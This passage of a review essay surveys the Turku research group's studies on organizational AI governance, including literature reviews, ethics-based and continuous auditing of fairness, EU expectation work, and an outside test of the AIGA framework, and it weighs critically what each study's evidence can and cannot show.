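The hourglass model sets out what an organization should do to govern AI. Mäntymäki and his colleagues have also studied what organizations already do and reviewed what other researchers have learned about it. Colleagues at Turku led most of these studies, with Mäntymäki as last author, a position that often goes to a senior researcher.

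### Many ideas, few observations

In *AI governance* (2023), Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues reviewed how researchers define organizational AI governance, what they write about and what they have yet to find out. They searched three databases for work published between 2010 and 2021, found 1,071 articles and kept 68, the oldest from 2017. Of these, 61 were conceptual papers, which develop ideas without collecting data. Four were literature reviews, and only three were empirical.

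Their selection method may have added to the imbalance. One of the five criteria they used to score articles rewarded citations, which new studies have had little time to collect. They also left out medical research. But a gap of 61 to three is probably too large to result from the method alone.

The articles had four themes: technology, stakeholders and their context, regulation, and processes such as audits and impact assessments. For each theme, Birkstedt and colleagues found that researchers had described the problems but knew little about how organizations dealt with them. For example, the articles mentioned more than 80 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, but hardly anyone had studied whether such guidelines change what developers do.

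Birkstedt and colleagues adopted the AIGA group's definition of AI governance and noted that its parts closely match the four themes. This match only weakly supports the definition, because three of the review's four authors had helped write it. The group's definition paper places AI governance inside IT governance, but the 68 articles in the review hardly mentioned IT governance. Birkstedt and colleagues suggest that this is because the field was too young or because their focus on ethics led them to miss such work.

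They recommend that organizations set up an AI oversight unit, similar to the data protection officer that EU law requires in some organizations. The unit would supervise governance, give advice and start staff training. It could fill a gap in the hourglass model, where the AI System Owner oversees a system's development and also approves its launch. However, Birkstedt and colleagues warn that review boards can themselves lack transparency and fail to represent the people affected.

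### Academic and practitioner advice

In *Implementing AI Governance*, Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues (2026) compared 48 empirical academic studies with 27 documents from the grey literature, which is material published outside academic channels, such as guidance from governments, consulting firms and AI companies. They examined how the two groups differ in their advice on governing data, algorithms and models.

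For the academic literature, they searched 11 information systems journals and two conferences, screened 1,501 studies and then followed up references. For the non-academic literature, they asked experts which organizations publish useful material and, with their help, listed 26. The team narrowed 292 documents from these organizations to 27. They excluded documents that were mainly marketing, purely technical or purely legal.

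They found three main differences:

| | Academic studies | Practitioner documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Principles, such as privacy and accountability | Policies, such as rules for keeping and deleting data |
| **Means** | Methods, such as testing training data for bias | Routine controls, such as limits on who can access a model |
| **Timing** | Mostly before launch | Mostly after launch |

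A lender that relied only on the academic studies might therefore test its scoring system thoroughly before launch but have no plan for handling complaints afterward. If it relied only on the practitioner documents, it might monitor the system every day without having decided what counts as a fair result. Khan and colleagues advise organizations to start from principles and connect each one to a daily practice.

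This is sensible advice, but some of their conclusions go further than the evidence. In their results, they describe the differences as matters of emphasis and give exceptions on both sides, but in their discussion they call them "structural" and suggest that many organizations may govern only one part of a system's life. The documents can't show that, since they contain what organizations publish and recommend, which may differ from what those organizations do.

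The age of the material may also partly explain the contrast in timing. The search covered January 2022 to March 2025, but several academic examples are from 2020 and 2021. The practitioner examples include documents that Anthropic published in 2024 and Google in 2025, when far more AI systems were in use and needed monitoring. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the practitioner documents more subjectively than the academic studies. One author did the coding, and the others discussed the interim results.

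### Auditing for fairness

In *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) reviewed research on audits that check AI against ethical principles. They asked how researchers understand those principles and what this research offers the people involved. From 3,331 search results, they selected 93 studies published before March 2022.

Fairness came up most often, in about 90% of studies, and transparency in nearly 60%. Only 25 studies discussed privacy and 13 discussed freedom or autonomy. None discussed sustainability, dignity or solidarity, although these appear in general guidelines on AI ethics.

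Despite the attention to fairness, researchers have not agreed on a test for it. Laine and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions. Many of the studies distinguish between group fairness, where a lender might approve Finnish speakers and Swedish speakers at similar rates, and individual fairness, where two applicants with similar finances get the same answer whatever their language. If one group has higher incomes on average, a lender that treats similar individuals alike will probably approve that group more often. An auditor therefore has to choose a definition first, and that choice can determine whether the lender passes.

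Privacy can also make it harder to audit a system for discrimination by native language. The auditor needs to know applicants' native languages, but a lender that takes privacy seriously may not have collected them. The hourglass model includes tasks for both protecting privacy and checking for discrimination, and the lender would have to settle the conflict itself.

Laine and colleagues classed 68 of the studies as empirical, a much higher share than in the review of AI governance. The largest group, 29 studies, used design science, in which researchers build something, such as an auditing tool, and evaluate it. Such studies can show that a tool detects bias in a dataset, but they reveal less about whether companies use the tool or correct the problems it finds. Laine and colleagues also found that auditors lacked standard methods for putting the principles into practice.

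*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, a study of working auditors by researchers outside the Turku group, reports broadly similar findings from interviews with 34 people in seven countries. The audits the interviewees described followed the stages of a financial audit and concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability. Most lacked a good way to measure success, and few auditors reported their results outside the company.

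### Continuous auditing and investors

An ordinary audit describes a system at one point in time, but an AI system's results can change when its developers retrain it or different people start using it.

In continuous auditing, software repeatedly checks a system against set criteria, ideally almost as fast as the system makes decisions, and alerts an auditor when something looks wrong. Suppose an auditor examines a lender's scoring system every January and finds similar approval rates for two language groups. In March the lender retrains the system on new data, and the rates move apart. A continuous audit could detect the difference as soon as the lender had made enough decisions to reveal it, rather than ten months later at the next yearly audit.

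Continuous auditing resembles the monitoring that the hourglass model assigns to the owners of systems and algorithms. The main difference is that an owner monitors a system to keep it working properly, while an auditor needs evidence to judge whether it meets a standard. Comparing approval rates is easy to automate, but judging whether rejected applicants understand the reasons they receive is much harder.

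Minkkinen led a 2022 paper with Laine and Mäntymäki that defined continuous auditing of AI and assessed tools and frameworks for it. The research group features it on its page *Responsible AI and AI governance*, along with a paper by Minkkinen, Anniina Niukkanen and Mäntymäki that considers investors' environmental, social and governance (ESG) analyses as a possible tool for auditing AI ethics. Investors already use these analyses to judge companies on matters that their accounts do not fully cover, such as emissions or working conditions.

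Investors can refuse to buy a company's shares, which gives them leverage that ethics researchers lack. However, an outside analyst usually depends on what the company discloses. A lender could describe sound governance in its annual report while its scoring system discriminated, and the analyst would not have the applicant data needed to find out.

### Interviews and EU documents

Mäntymäki's group also studied how people responded to the EU's plans for responsible AI. An early paper, *Towards Ecosystems for Responsible AI*, examined the expectations in five important EU documents. An ecosystem here is a network of interdependent organizations, such as developers, auditors and regulators.

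Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki (2022) combined EU documents with interviews in *Co-shaping an ecosystem for responsible AI*. From the documents, they identified four expectations that together form the EU's "technological frame", a shared set of assumptions about what a technology is for and how it should develop. From the interviews, they identified five kinds of "expectation work", the deliberate actions people take to create or negotiate expectations.

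Of these five responses, reproducing, translating and extending the EU's expectations fit its frame, but scrutinizing and rooting do not. People in the field therefore help shape the EU's vision of responsible AI as well as respond to it. Mäntymäki's statement that Europe was about to lead the world in responsible AI could arguably count as reproducing an expectation. Interviews are good for finding this range of responses, but they can't show how common each one is.

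Birkstedt came closer to daily practice in his thesis. One of its articles draws on interviews with 13 organizations that were ahead of others in using AI, and identifies four practices through which they put ethical principles to work. Another examines organizations that provide AI-assisted services in high-risk areas. It identifies seven influences on how they govern AI:

- the number of AI systems they have
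- their industry
- regulation
- customers' expectations
- culture and values
- strategic priorities
- the maturity of their technology and processes

Birkstedt distinguishes four approaches, which he calls differentiating, pragmatic, risk-taking and disinterested. The disinterested approach is notable because the organizations worked in areas where mistakes can seriously harm people. If any of the organizations that took it were Finnish, it also fits poorly with Mäntymäki's favourable view of Finnish organizations.

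Samuli Laato led a 2022 study with Mäntymäki and others on governance in machine learning development. Birkstedt and colleagues cite it in arguing that organizations should build governance into the methods their developers already use. A developer is more likely to run a bias test that is a normal step before release than one described in a separate ethics document.

### Outside pressure and generative AI at work

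Generative AI makes governance harder partly because an employee can start using a chatbot without any formal project. In *AI Governance as a Mediator Between Institutional Pressures and Workplace Use*, Pervez, Minkkinen and colleagues (2025) considered how pressure on an organization might affect what its employees do. They used institutional theory, which distinguishes between coercive pressure (such as laws), normative pressure (such as professional standards) and mimetic pressure (the urge to copy other organizations).

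They propose that governance mediates the effect of these pressures, meaning that the pressures act at least partly through governance. For example, a new law might lead a bank to write rules on generative AI, and employees might then use the technology more because they know what the bank allows. The law may also affect employees directly, if they read about it and change their habits.

Researchers can test whether governance mediates the effect of legal pressure on use with the kind of model Mäntymäki used for Habbo. In an invented example, the coefficient from legal pressure to governance is 0.5, and the coefficient from governance to use is 0.4 with pressure held constant. The indirect effect is their product, 0.20. If the direct effect of pressure on use is 0.10, the total effect is 0.30, and two thirds of it occurs through governance.

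Pervez and colleagues give no such figures because their paper presents a conceptual framework rather than survey results. They also suggest that governance may strengthen or weaken the effect of outside pressure, which statisticians call moderation. In the bank example, governance would be a moderator if the law changed employees' behaviour more in banks that already had good rules. A future survey would need a separate test for this.

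*Making Sense of AI Benefits* (Madan and Ashok, 2024) shows that such surveys are feasible. The study used 272 survey responses and 38 interviews from Canadian public administration to test how institutional pressures affect the benefits that people see in AI. It does not test the Turku model, however, because its outcome was perceived benefits.

### The DYNAMO project

Researchers at Laurea University of Applied Sciences in Finland planned to create their own governance structure for DYNAMO, an EU-funded project that develops AI tools to help health care, energy and marine transport organizations withstand cyberattacks and other disruptions. They then found the AIGA framework and decided to adapt it instead.

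Burns, Edelberg and colleagues asked in *AI Governance* (2025) whether the framework could help DYNAMO comply with the EU's AI Act. They compared AIGA's publications with official guidance on the Act and concluded that the task list "provides excellent guidance". DYNAMO was still developing its algorithms, so it could include the tasks from the start.

Their main criticism was that the framework could guide the project only in general terms, because each algorithm needed its own assessment and each sector needed different algorithms, some of which did not exist yet. They expected to do most of the governance "on the fly" and thought the tasks needed adapting to each sector's conditions and stakeholders.

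The study is useful as an outside opinion but does not test the framework. Burns and colleagues call it work in progress and had not yet carried out the tasks. They describe the framework's eight components without matching individual tasks to individual duties in the Act, so a reader can't see which duties the tasks might leave out. They also treat DYNAMO as high-risk because of the sectors it serves. Classification under the Act depends more on what each system does, and under its recitals, components used only for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Some of DYNAMO's tools may therefore be subject to fewer duties than the team assumed.

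### Does governance reduce harm?

None of these studies measures whether people suffer less harm when an organization governs its AI well. Birkstedt and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had largely not studied the outcomes of governance, and the later Turku studies don't examine them either.

Some evidence suggests that having a framework is not enough. In a survey for the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap*, nearly nine in ten organizations had a formal governance framework, but only about one in five said it worked. The organizations were rating themselves, and a framework they consider effective may still miss discrimination.

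*Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (dos Santos and Mosconi, 2026) found that superficial approvals made it easier for organizations to put AI into use, while substantial safeguards held it back. A company that judges its governance by how quickly it launches systems could therefore end up preferring superficial approvals. Deployment figures don't show whether the safeguards stopped harmful systems or merely delayed useful ones.

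They also found that governance tends to fail when an organization buys AI from a vendor and has little access to the system or control over it. This matters for the hourglass model because many of its tasks require testing an algorithm or inspecting its data. A lender that rents its scoring system may be able to name an Algorithm Owner, but that person may be unable to examine the algorithm.

A direct test would have to measure harm. For instance, researchers could follow several lenders as they adopted the 67 tasks at different times, and check whether wrongful loan refusals fell at each lender afterward. They would need the lenders' records and an agreed definition of a wrongful refusal.
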